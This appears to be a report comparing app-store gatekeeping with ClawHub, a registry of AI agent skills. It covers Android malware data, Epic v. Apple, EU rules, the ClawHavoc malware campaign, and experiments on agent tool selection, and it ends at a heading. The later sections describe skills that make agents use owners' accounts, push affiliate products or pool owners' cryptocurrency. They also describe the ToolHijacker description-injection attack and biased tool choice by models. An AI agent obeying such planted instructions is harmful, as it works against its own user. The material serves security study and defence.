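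Kotzias and colleagues measured how often devices encounter unwanted apps, which rejection counts don't show. They used records from June to September 2019 from 12 million Android devices running a security company's antivirus app. The records often showed which program had installed an app, so the researchers could trace the app to a store, a web browser or another source. They called an app file unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it. This includes malware, such as programs that steal bank details, and nuisances, such as very aggressive advertising. Over the four months, 18.3 percent of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app.

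| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of the source's app files | Risk per install (Google Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Backups and phone transfers | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Package installers (mostly manual installation) | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 19 |
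| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 19 |

The last column is calculated from the first two. A source's share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs gives its risk relative to the average. The last column is that figure divided by the same figure for Google Play. For other app stores, this is (10.4/5.7) / (67.5/87.2), or 2.4.

Google Play had a much lower proportion of bad files than other stores but still delivered two-thirds of the unwanted installs, because it delivered 87 percent of all installs. An attacker who gets an app past Google's reviewers can reach far more people than one who gets it into a small store, which makes Google Play the most tempting target even though it is the safest store. Other stores were five times as risky as Google Play when measured by files, but only 2.4 times as risky when measured by installs. Relative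 to their share of files, bad files must therefore have attracted a larger share of users on Google Play than elsewhere.

Rival stores also differed greatly from each other. Unwanted files made up 0.7 percent of what Amazon's store installed and 0.9 percent for the phone maker Vivo's, close to Google Play's 0.6 percent. The figure was 10.5 percent for Bazaar, an Iranian store, and 11.7 percent for Huawei's. Manual installation was much riskier, though some people who installed files manually may have deliberately chosen a tool that antivirus products flag.

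The sample came mainly from North America, Europe and Japan, and included few devices in China, where many people use other stores. The researchers had antivirus reports for only 13 percent of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true rates were probably higher. The data are seven years old and cover no iPhones.

Security companies have since found malicious apps that got through review at both official stores. Zscaler counted 239 on Google Play between June 2024 and May 2025, with a total of 42 million downloads. In February 2025 Kaspersky described SparkCat, malicious code in apps on both Google Play and the App Store that searched users' photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Zscaler and Kaspersky both sell protection against such threats, and neither finding shows what share of a store's apps are malicious.

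Google's estimate of the risk from sideloading is far higher than the 2019 study's. daily.dev's *Android developer verification* reports Google's claim that malware is 90 times more common from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. The two results may be closer than they look, because Google counts malware while Kotzias and colleagues also counted nuisances, and sideloading by hand was already about 19 times as risky per install in their data. However, Google gave its figure while announcing new rules on sideloading, which the figure helps to justify.

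### Google's identity checks beyond its own store

Under those rules, developers have to register their apps and verify their identity with Google even if they never use Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) describes a first stage in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand that covers seven stores, including those of Samsung and Xiaomi. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) confirms that this stage took effect on September 30, 2026. Google will extend the rules worldwide in January 2027, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing government ID.

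People can still install an unregistered app, but they need either a developer's tool or a procedure that includes a 24-hour wait. Google designed the procedure partly to resist scams in which a caller pressures someone into installing malware. The wait gives the victim a day to think or ask a relative. For the same reason, Google stops people from switching off Play Protect during a phone call.

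Checking developers' identities can make bans harder to evade. Kotzias and colleagues found one developer that spread its apps over many Google Play accounts, so that some apps could stay in the store if Google closed one account. Google can find all of a developer's accounts more easily if each is linked to the same verified person or company. Criminals can evade the checks by borrowing or buying someone else's identity, and two months of checks in four countries is too little to tell how many will.

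The rules also give Google a new power to make an app in a rival store hard to install, by refusing or cancelling a registration. So developers who left Google Play to escape Google's control will still depend on Google.

### Commissions and Epic v. Apple

Apple's standard commission on digital purchases inside apps was 30 percent for many years, or 15 percent for certain developers. To protect this income, Apple required developers to use its payment system and banned steering, which means telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. A developer that rejected these terms could leave, but it would lose its iPhone customers.

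Epic Games tested these rules in 2020 by adding its own payment option to its game *Fortnite*. Apple removed the game and Epic sued. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal district court in northern California, rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that the steering ban broke California's law on unfair competition. She ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. The Federalist Society notes that the order was 75 words long and didn't mention commissions.

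Apple began allowing links to outside payment options in January 2024 but charged up to 27 percent on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. A developer that also paid a card processor 3 percent saved nothing by avoiding Apple's own system. IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports that Apple also restricted the links' placement, design and wording. Apple could charge for payments it didn't process because developers had no other way to reach iPhone users.

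In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on purchases made through external links. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that Apple may charge for the costs of supporting links once the district court approves a rate, but collects nothing until then. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15 percent for standard apps, 10 percent for subscription renewals and partner programmes, and 5 percent for small businesses. Epic argues that Apple's own numbers support a fee of zero.

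Apple has taken the contempt ruling to the Supreme Court. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), schedules oral argument for January 11, 2027. The justices agreed to decide only whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't address what the company did, the question set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). If Apple wins, it will still have to allow links but may have more freedom to charge for them. *Fortnite* was missing from the American App Store for almost five years, until May 2025. Few developers could go without their iPhone customers for that long while they fought Apple in court.

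Epic sued Google as well, and in December 2023 a jury found that Google held an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution. Android already allowed other stores, but alternatives limit a store's power only if enough customers use them. Most Android users didn't, as Google Play's 87 percent share of installs in the 2019 study suggests.

### Apple under European and British rules

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let other companies distribute iPhone apps and to let developers steer customers to outside offers. Apple allowed rival stores in 2024 but introduced a "Core Technology Fee" of €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, after the first million. Without an exemption, an app with 3 million such installations and €1 million in sales would have owed Apple all of its revenue. OSNews' *Apple's Core Technology Fee and other hurdles are illegal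 under the DMA* quotes the European Commission's complaint that the fee discouraged developers from leaving, and that Apple made installation from other sources burdensome and confusing.

The Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 because Apple had not let developers inform customers of outside offers and direct them there free of charge (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). Apple then loosened the restrictions on links but introduced more complicated fees. A year after the fine, the Coalition for App Fairness, which lobbies for developers, complained in its *DMA Health Check* that Apple still showed a warning screen to deter people from following links.

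In July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to the decision that made iOS and the App Store subject to the law, as iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026) reports. Apple (2026) announced new terms the following month, and they took effect on October 1:

| How the customer gets the app and pays | Standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, with Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
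| App Store, with another payment system in the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, with a link to an outside website | 15% | 10% |
| Another store or the web | 5% | none |

The 5 percent commission replaces the fee per installation, so the app in the example would now owe €50,000. This makes rival stores much more practical for free or cheap apps with many users. Apple also allowed more kinds of companies to run a store or offer apps on their own websites. In Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), the head of Aptoide, a rival store, welcomed the change, but Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy objected that a 5 percent charge on apps Apple doesn't distribute still gives it a large advantage over competitors.

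The Commission welcomed the terms and promised to monitor them. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for not imposing periodic penalties, although Apple hadn't complied since the April 2025 decision. More than two years passed between the first version of the fees and one the Commission would accept, and Apple kept collecting money throughout.

British authorities have reached similar conclusions about Apple's power. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which allows the regulator to set rules for each company. In February 2026 both companies offered commitments to review and rank apps fairly. The Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in October 2025, in a class action for British customers, that Apple had charged developers excessive commissions.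 It considered 17.5 percent a reasonable rate for app sales and found that developers had passed half of the overcharge to customers. Damages could reach £1.5 billion, and Apple said it would appeal.

### Removals at governments' request

A government that wants an app removed can pressure the company that controls installation, without having to find the developer or the users. In 2017 Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store. People in China use VPNs, which encrypt their connection, to get around internet censorship, and the government required VPN providers to have a licence. Apple told two American senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps that year, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company had to obey the law wherever it did business. Android users in China could still install a VPN provider's app from a file, but iPhone users needed an App Store account from another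 country.

Apple now routinely removes apps at the request of governments. Its transparency report for 2022 lists 1,474 such removals, 1,435 of them in mainland China. Many of the apps were unlicensed games, so the total is a poor measure of political censorship, but Apple uses the same procedure to remove a game as to remove a VPN.

In the United States, Apple removed ICEBlock on October 2, 2025. The app let people report sightings of immigration officers nearby, and Apple's reviewers had approved it earlier that year. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded its removal. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks to officers. No court had ruled that the app was illegal. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December 2025, arguing that officials had violated his right to free speech by pressuring Apple. People who had already installed the app could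 still use it, but no one else could get it, and Aaron had never made an Android version.

Officials needed to persuade only one company, whether or not the app endangered officers. Google's identity checks could make such pressure more effective on Android, because a developer who distributes a controversial app outside Google Play will have to register with Google under a real name or ask users to go through the procedure for unregistered apps.

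### Fake reviews, charts and scam apps

Stores rank apps partly by ratings and downloads, both of which can be bought. In *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019), Martens and Maalej questioned 43 sellers of fake reviews without revealing that they were researchers. They also compared 60,000 fake reviews with 62 million reviews from the App Store. The fakes differed in their ratings, timing and reviewers, and a fairly simple program used these differences to catch 91 percent of them in a test where one review in ten was fake. But the program was trained on fakes the researchers had already identified, and sellers can change their methods once a store starts looking for these patterns.

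Apple blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025, about 15 percent of the 1.3 billion it processed, and Google blocked 160 million. Google also counters "review bombing", where people flood an app with bad ratings, and estimates that it saved targeted apps from losing half a star on average. A developer can therefore manipulate a ranking by making a competitor's app look worse, without improving its own.

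Paying people to install an app raises its download count. Farooqi and colleagues studied this practice in *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (2020) and found that some campaigns also paid users to open an app regularly or buy something in it, which made the app look popular by several measures. They found evidence that paid campaigns improved apps' standing in the store and helped developers raise money from investors, and that Google enforced its rules against such campaigns loosely. In 2025, Apple kept about 11,500 apps off its charts and 7,800 out of its search results. As with rejections, the number of manipulated apps that remained is unknown.

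A good rating can make a scam more convincing. In 2021 the Washington Post reported that a man had lost bitcoin worth about $600,000 to a fake version of the Trezor wallet app, which he found in the App Store with a rating close to five stars. Apple said the developer had submitted it as an encryption app and later turned it into a wallet. The newspaper also examined the store's 1,000 highest-earning apps that year and judged nearly 2 percent to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. Apple earned a commission on those purchases. Some apps charged high subscription prices for very little, a kind of fraud that a search for malicious code won't detect.

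Epic's lawsuit also revealed an internal message in which Eric Friedman, who ran an anti-fraud team at Apple, compared the app review process to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. The message predates Apple's current AI tools by years, but Friedman knew far more than any outsider about the apps that got through.

### Apple's security argument for exclusive control

Apple argues that users are safer when it controls both installation and payment. After the EU's steering decision, it told 9to5Mac that the Commission's actions threatened users' privacy and security. It also argues that no store operator takes responsibility for apps downloaded from the web or monitors them, so a dishonest developer could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed.

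The Android data support part of this. Rival stores were riskier than Google Play on average, and installing files by hand was riskier still. But rival stores and package installers together accounted for only about 21 percent of unwanted installs. Blocking both completely would have prevented at most that share, and less if some users had then found a similar app on Google Play. Apple could fairly reply that the 21 percent may include more than its share of the worst malware, since the study counts an app that shows irritating ads the same as one that steals bank passwords. iPhones also restrict apps more tightly than Android phones did in 2019, so the figures for iPhones could be higher or lower.

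Safety checks don't require a single store, either. Amazon's store did almost as well as Google Play in the same study. In the EU, Apple reviews every iPhone app from outside its store for serious threats and basic functionality, a process it calls notarisation. It has long offered something similar on Macs, whose owners can install software from anywhere. If notarisation works, users can have a choice of stores and still get Apple's protection against malware, though not its checks on content and business practices. Apple still keeps some control, because it can refuse an app that another store wants to sell.

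The argument is weakest for payments. A link to a developer's website doesn't install code on the phone, so malware rates are irrelevant. There is some risk of fraud, because Apple can't block a stolen card or help with a refund when it doesn't process the payment. Apple's new European terms address part of that risk directly by requiring a parent's involvement for customers under 18 and banning such links for those under 13, and neither measure depends on a 15 percent commission.

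## ClawHub: malware in a registry of agent skills

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and use the internet. By March 2026, more than 250,000 users had bookmarked it with a star on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*. Owners can extend it with skills from ClawHub, the project's official registry. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills when it opened in January to nearly 50,000 in April. It attracted an organised malware campaign in its first weeks, whereas Apple and Google developed app review over many years.

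### What an installed skill can do

Every skill has a main file of instructions in ordinary language, and some also contain scripts or reference material. When an agent judges from a skill's description that the skill would help with a task, it loads the full instructions and follows them. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, examined the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of May 31, 2026. About 80 percent had no files beyond the instructions, and only 10 percent included code files.

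A malicious skill can do a lot of damage with text alone. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent that runs it. If the owner has connected the agent to an email account, a calendar and a company's servers, a malicious skill can use all of them through the owner's signed-in sessions, so its author doesn't need to find a flaw in any software. Owners can limit the damage by running OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, but they have to set this up themselves.

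### The ClawHavoc campaign

Under the rules in OpenClaw's early documentation, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload a skill to ClawHub. ClawHub's ranking took stars and downloads into account, and publishers can inflate download counts.

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese antivirus company's emergency response team, dates the first malicious skill to January 27, 2026. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The security company Koi (2026) exposed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Koi had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to the campaign.

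Most of these skills came with long, professional-looking documentation that told users to install a separate program first. That program was the malware, and the skills themselves contained none. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, describes an example in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). No engine flagged the file because it held almost no code, and VirusTotal identified the danger only by having a language model read the instructions.

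The attackers mainly wanted money and passwords. Mac users got a program called Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, private chats and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi counted 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 that posed as YouTube utilities and 29 with names similar to ClawHub's. Another skill, outside the main campaign, posed as a weather tool and sent its author a settings file that can contain the user's keys to paid AI services.

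At first, ClawHub's maintainers removed malicious skills by hand. The security company Snyk (2026) describes one skill that had 7,743 downloads when the maintainers removed it on February 3. The attacker returned the same day under a slightly different name. On February 5, Antiy CERT still found 60 malicious packages from one author, with 14,285 downloads in total. Not every download produced a victim, since automated programs and researchers also download skills, and some users will have ignored the request to install something else.

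Steinberger also added a way to report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three or four users had reported (sources differ on the number). This let users react faster than moderators could, but a publisher with a few accounts could use it to hide a competitor's skill until a moderator restored it. ClawHub threatened to ban people who abused the feature.

By February 9, ClawHub was sending every skill to VirusTotal, as Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's language model judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and would miss some skills that manipulate an agent through language.

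### How many skills were malicious

Published figures for the share of bad skills on ClawHub range from 0.3 percent to more than 30 percent, and several come from studies that measured different things. *ClawdPwned* is an early audit against a standard list of security risks for language models. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, separated skills confirmed as malicious from skills with serious security problems. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) collected the labels that ClawHub itself displayed.

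| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | What the source counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | Early in the year | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koi | February 1 | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 3 | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 3 | 3,984 | At least one critical security issue | 534 | 13.4% |
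| Antiy CERT | February 5 | Historical repository | Malicious packages | 1,184 | – |
| Koi | February 16 | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | Under 8% |
| Hu and colleagues | March 18 | 26,502 | Labelled suspicious or malicious | Over 9,000 | Over 30% |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31 | 67,453 | Malicious verdict | 206 | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31 | 67,453 | Suspicious verdict | 25,504 | 37.8% |

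Dates and registry size explain part of the spread. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but its share of the registry fell because the registry grew even faster. Antiy CERT's total is the highest count of malicious items because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. It may also include several versions of one skill, which would help explain why Antiy CERT attributed 677 packages to an account when VirusTotal had counted 314 skills from it three days earlier. The May dataset's 206 skills are only those still in the public registry after months of removals, so they don't show how many malicious skills attackers had uploaded by then.

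Koi's count of 341 and Snyk's count of 76 are still hard to reconcile, because both teams checked their findings by hand and their dates are only two days apart. Snyk's researchers worked from a copy of the registry and acknowledge that their figure is too low, which probably explains part of the difference.

There were fewer attackers than any of these counts suggest. Antiy CERT traced the 1,184 packages it counted to 12 accounts, two of which published 90 percent of them. A cap on how many skills a new account can publish would have stopped most of this campaign, or at least forced the attackers to prepare many more accounts in advance.

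The highest percentages mostly describe skills that are insecure or poorly documented. A developer may accidentally leave a password in the text or ask for more access than the skill needs. Hu and colleagues found that the publishers with the most risky skills were generally those with the most skills overall, and many were companies with no bad intentions. In an April case recorded in ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), a skill for publishing and promoting other skills got a "suspicious" verdict because its author hadn't declared the tools and accounts it needed. An insecure skill can still cause its user to lose money or data, but its developer can usually fix it, whereas the only sensible response to a password stealer is to remove it.

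### Five skills that passed the scanners

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, after scanning had begun, and found five malicious skills that users could still download. Two posed as assistants for a trading website and led to a program that steals data from Macs. Both followed the same pattern as more than 300 ClawHavoc skills but used a new server and a new program. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

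A third skill delivered malware from the original campaign, in a form that many scanners skip. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly identified it in March, but it was still available in mid-May, and VirusTotal rated it clean.

The remaining two skills contained nothing that an antivirus engine would recognise. One claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Every time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server and had the agent recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. Review farms in Google's results make money the same way, but here the recommendation comes from the user's own assistant. The other skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token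 cheaply before the agents got any, and sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five examples prove that scanning could fail in several ways, but they don't show how often it did. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these threats, and its products now include Koi's, so the two best-known investigations of ClawHub share a commercial interest.

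### When scanners disagree

The dataset from Koc and colleagues is broader, because it includes the results of three scanners for nearly every skill. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware, flagged 5,225 skills. A static analysis program, which searches text and code for dangerous patterns without running the code, flagged 4,434. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model, looks for hidden instructions, excessive access and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behavior. It flagged 32,856 skills, almost half the registry.

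To compare two scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two scanners is 100 percent if they flag exactly the same skills and 0 if they flag none in common. No pair exceeded 10.4 percent. Only 468 skills, or 0.69 percent of the dataset, were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by just one.

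These figures are low partly because SkillSpector flags skills much more often. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, their overlap would have been at most 4,434/32,856, or 13.5 percent. The last column below gives this upper limit for each pair.

| Scanners | Flagged by both | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% |
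| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% |

SkillSpector flagged 79 percent of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with about 49 percent expected by chance. The small overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis, shown in the first row, is more surprising. They flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

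OpenClaw says each scanner looks for a different risk, so scanners can disagree without any of them being inaccurate. A flag from only one scanner may be a correct detection that the others weren't designed to make, or it may be a false alarm. Two scanners can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove they are right. Measuring accuracy would require checking a sample of skills and recording which ones were harmful, and the first version of the dataset contains no such labels.

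Each skill has an overall verdict from ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, but this is a poor substitute. An OpenAI model produced nearly all the verdicts, and it was given the three scanners' results first. Of the 206 skills judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8 percent, which may be partly because the model relied on VirusTotal's results. SkillSpector had flagged only 14, or 6.8 percent. Koc and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the two tools detect different dangers. But they also report that the other 192 skills had no SkillSpector result at all, which would mean that SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill it assessed. The 6.8 percent therefore can't be read as its detection rate.

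The dataset shows that a registry's choice of scanner largely determines which skills it treats as dangerous. About a quarter of the malicious verdicts came without a flag from any of the three scanners and were based on other evidence, such as the skill's origin and moderation history.

### Why a good scanner raises mostly false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 2 percent are malicious, close to the share that Snyk's researchers confirmed. A scanner catches 90 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 180 of the 200 malicious skills and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only 27 percent of its 670 alarms are correct. If *p* is the malicious share, *c* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills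 that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Removing malicious skills from the registry increases the share of the scanner's alarms that are false. If only 0.3 percent of the skills are malicious, the same scanner raises 27 correct alarms and about 499 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms are wrong. Developers will then have more reason to complain about the scanner, and users will have more reason to ignore it.

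A registry could require two scanners to flag a skill before blocking it. If both have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently, they will both flag 162 of the 200 malicious skills and only about 25 harmless ones. That is far fewer false alarms than a single scanner would raise, but the registry would miss 38 malicious skills instead of 20. The calculation fails if the scanners look for different things. Requiring both VirusTotal and SkillSpector to flag a skill would let through malware that only VirusTotal detects and manipulative instructions that only SkillSpector detects.

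People could review the flagged skills instead. OpenClaw scans thousands of publications a day, so at the rates in the first example, its reviewers would have to examine more than a hundred flagged skills daily. Apple, with its hundreds of reviewers, may be able to handle this, but it is a lot for an open-source project. ClawHub relies mostly on a language model to judge skills and shows SkillSpector's findings to users as advice. Blocking everything SkillSpector flags would remove nearly half the registry, including a third of the skills ClawScan classifies as clean.

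### ClawHub's present rules

Since June 1, 2026, ClawHub has checked each new version of a skill before publishing it, whereas the VirusTotal scan it introduced in February ran after publication. Each skill now has a "Skill Card" that records who published it, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. By April, ClawHub had raised the minimum age for a publisher's GitHub account from 7 to 14 days, according to a user's guide on ClawHub.

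OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the labels that users see. "Pass" means the audit found nothing above low risk, "Review" and "Warn" call for increasing caution, and "Malicious" means users should not install the skill. A separate risk level describes how much power a skill has, so a legitimate tool that posts to a social media account may get a "Review" label with medium risk. OpenClaw warns that a pass doesn't guarantee safety.

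OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lets moderators hide a publisher's listings during an investigation, ban accounts, and restore skills after a mistake. Banned publishers can appeal. ClawHub's rules also go beyond protecting the person who installs a skill. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans skills built to scam people, invade privacy or evade defences. In the May dataset, a browser tool got a malicious verdict because its author promoted it as a way around websites' bot protection. ClawHub has good reasons to refuse such a tool, but the case shows that "malicious" can mean a breach of policy as well as malware.

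### Attacks since the summer of 2026

In June, outsiders were found to have published listings on ClawHub under official-looking names (Underhill, 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*). DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reports that Manifold Security found 23 such listings and no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub removed the listings within days and tightened its control over names. The Model Context Protocol registry's name checks prevent this kind of impersonation.

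A test that same month exposed a weakness that is harder to fix. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces, where it passed every check, and then changed the online content that the skill linked to. Daily rescans may not reveal such a change, because the skill itself stays the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found in February that 2.9 percent of ClawHub's skills relied on outside content that could control their behaviour. Some of their developers probably just wanted an easy way to send out updates, but anyone who controls that content can also turn the skill against its users.

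The largest known campaign since then targeted skills.sh, a rival registry run by the cloud company Vercel. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found no critical issues among its 100 most popular skills, and suggested that popularity helped to filter out bad ones. Attackers later got around that filter by copying existing skills, waiting until the copies had many installations, and only then adding instructions to steal passwords and keys. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had 1.7 million installations in total, though the number of people affected is unknown. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills researchers had identified, but people who had installed them had to delete them by hand. Zenity (2026), the security company that discovered the campaign, now offers a service that runs skills in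 a contained environment and monitors what they do. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate kind of test, but say its cost makes it hard to apply to a whole registry.

Another campaign has been spreading fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July. The copies install a password stealer on Windows computers. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one was still listed on skills.sh in late November after passing three security scans. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original account is gone, but that the company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories still carrying the malware on November 26. OpenClaw's users can also load skills from their own disks without going through ClawHub. Criminals and developers whom ClawHub rejects by mistake can therefore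 still reach users, whereas iPhone developers rejected by the App Store usually can't.

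## Experiments on how agents choose tools

An agent decides which of ClawHub's skills to load by reading descriptions written by the skills' publishers. Agents choose tools in much the same way, and several research groups have measured how much a seller can influence the choice by changing a tool's description. Most of their experiments involve tools, but a router that ranks agents by their descriptions has the same weakness.

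### Retrieval and selection

When the collection of tools is large, an agent chooses one in two steps. A retriever compares the request's embedding with that of every tool description and keeps the best *k* matches, often five. A language model then reads those *k* descriptions and picks one. The retriever usually scores matches by cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths.

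Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If a request for a weather forecast has the embedding (3, 4) and a weather tool's description has (4, 3), their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A flight-booking tool at (4, −3) scores 0. If the developer of a second weather tool rewrites its description to sound more like users' requests, and the description's embedding moves to (5, 12), the second tool scores 63/65, or 0.97. It now ranks above the first tool, although its forecasts are no better than before.

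A tool has to get through both steps, so

chance that the agent chooses a tool = chance that the retriever returns it × chance that the model then selects it

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, designed an attack called ToolHijacker with a separate piece of text for each step. One piece matches likely requests, and the other pushes the model to select the tool. They tried the pieces separately and together on one task, with OpenAI's GPT-4o making the selection:

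| Text in the malicious description | Retriever returned it | Agent chose it | Chosen when returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches requests only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Pushes the model only | 65% | 63% | 97% |
| Both | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. GPT-4o nearly always rejected the description that only matched requests. It nearly always accepted the one that only urged the model to choose it, but the retriever left that description out about a third of the time. A defence could therefore work at either retrieval or selection.

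Some routers skip the second step. A sample router in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives each task to the agent whose description is most similar to it, so a seller only has to write the closest match. An honest tool sometimes matches the request better, however, which is why ToolHijacker's success fell from 99 to 89 percent when Shi and colleagues had the retriever return a single tool.

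### Preferences without any manipulation

Models favour some tools even when nobody is trying to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten kinds of task, with five interchangeable tools and 100 requests for each. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. A model with no preference would choose each tool 20 percent of the time. Their measure of bias is

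bias = ½ × (|*P*₁ − 1/*K*| + … + |*P*ₖ − 1/*K*|)

Here *K* is the number of tools and each *P* is the share of choices that went to one of them. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools it can't exceed 0.8. Averaged over the ten tasks, it ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The same formula, applied to positions in the list, measures position bias, which ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's bias was entirely toward the first position, it chose the tool listed first about 70 percent of the time. An operator can spread this advantage among the tools by shuffling the list, but preferences for particular tools are harder to remove.

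Of the seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured, the best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description resembled the request. Together, the seven explained less than 40 percent of the variation in share. They also trained a small Qwen3 model further on text full of references to one tool, and that tool's share rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. An established product that appears all over the web may therefore have an advantage that a newcomer can't overcome by writing a better description.

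Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools. Hadfield and Koh treat mistakes as harmless when they are independent and average out. That condition would fail in a market where agents shared these preferences.

The formula may count some good judgement as bias, because an even split is a fair standard only if the tools are equally good, and these tools were matched only by function. GPT-4.1 mini underused one weather tool even when it had no alternative, perhaps because it couldn't operate the tool correctly.

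### Persuasive and false descriptions

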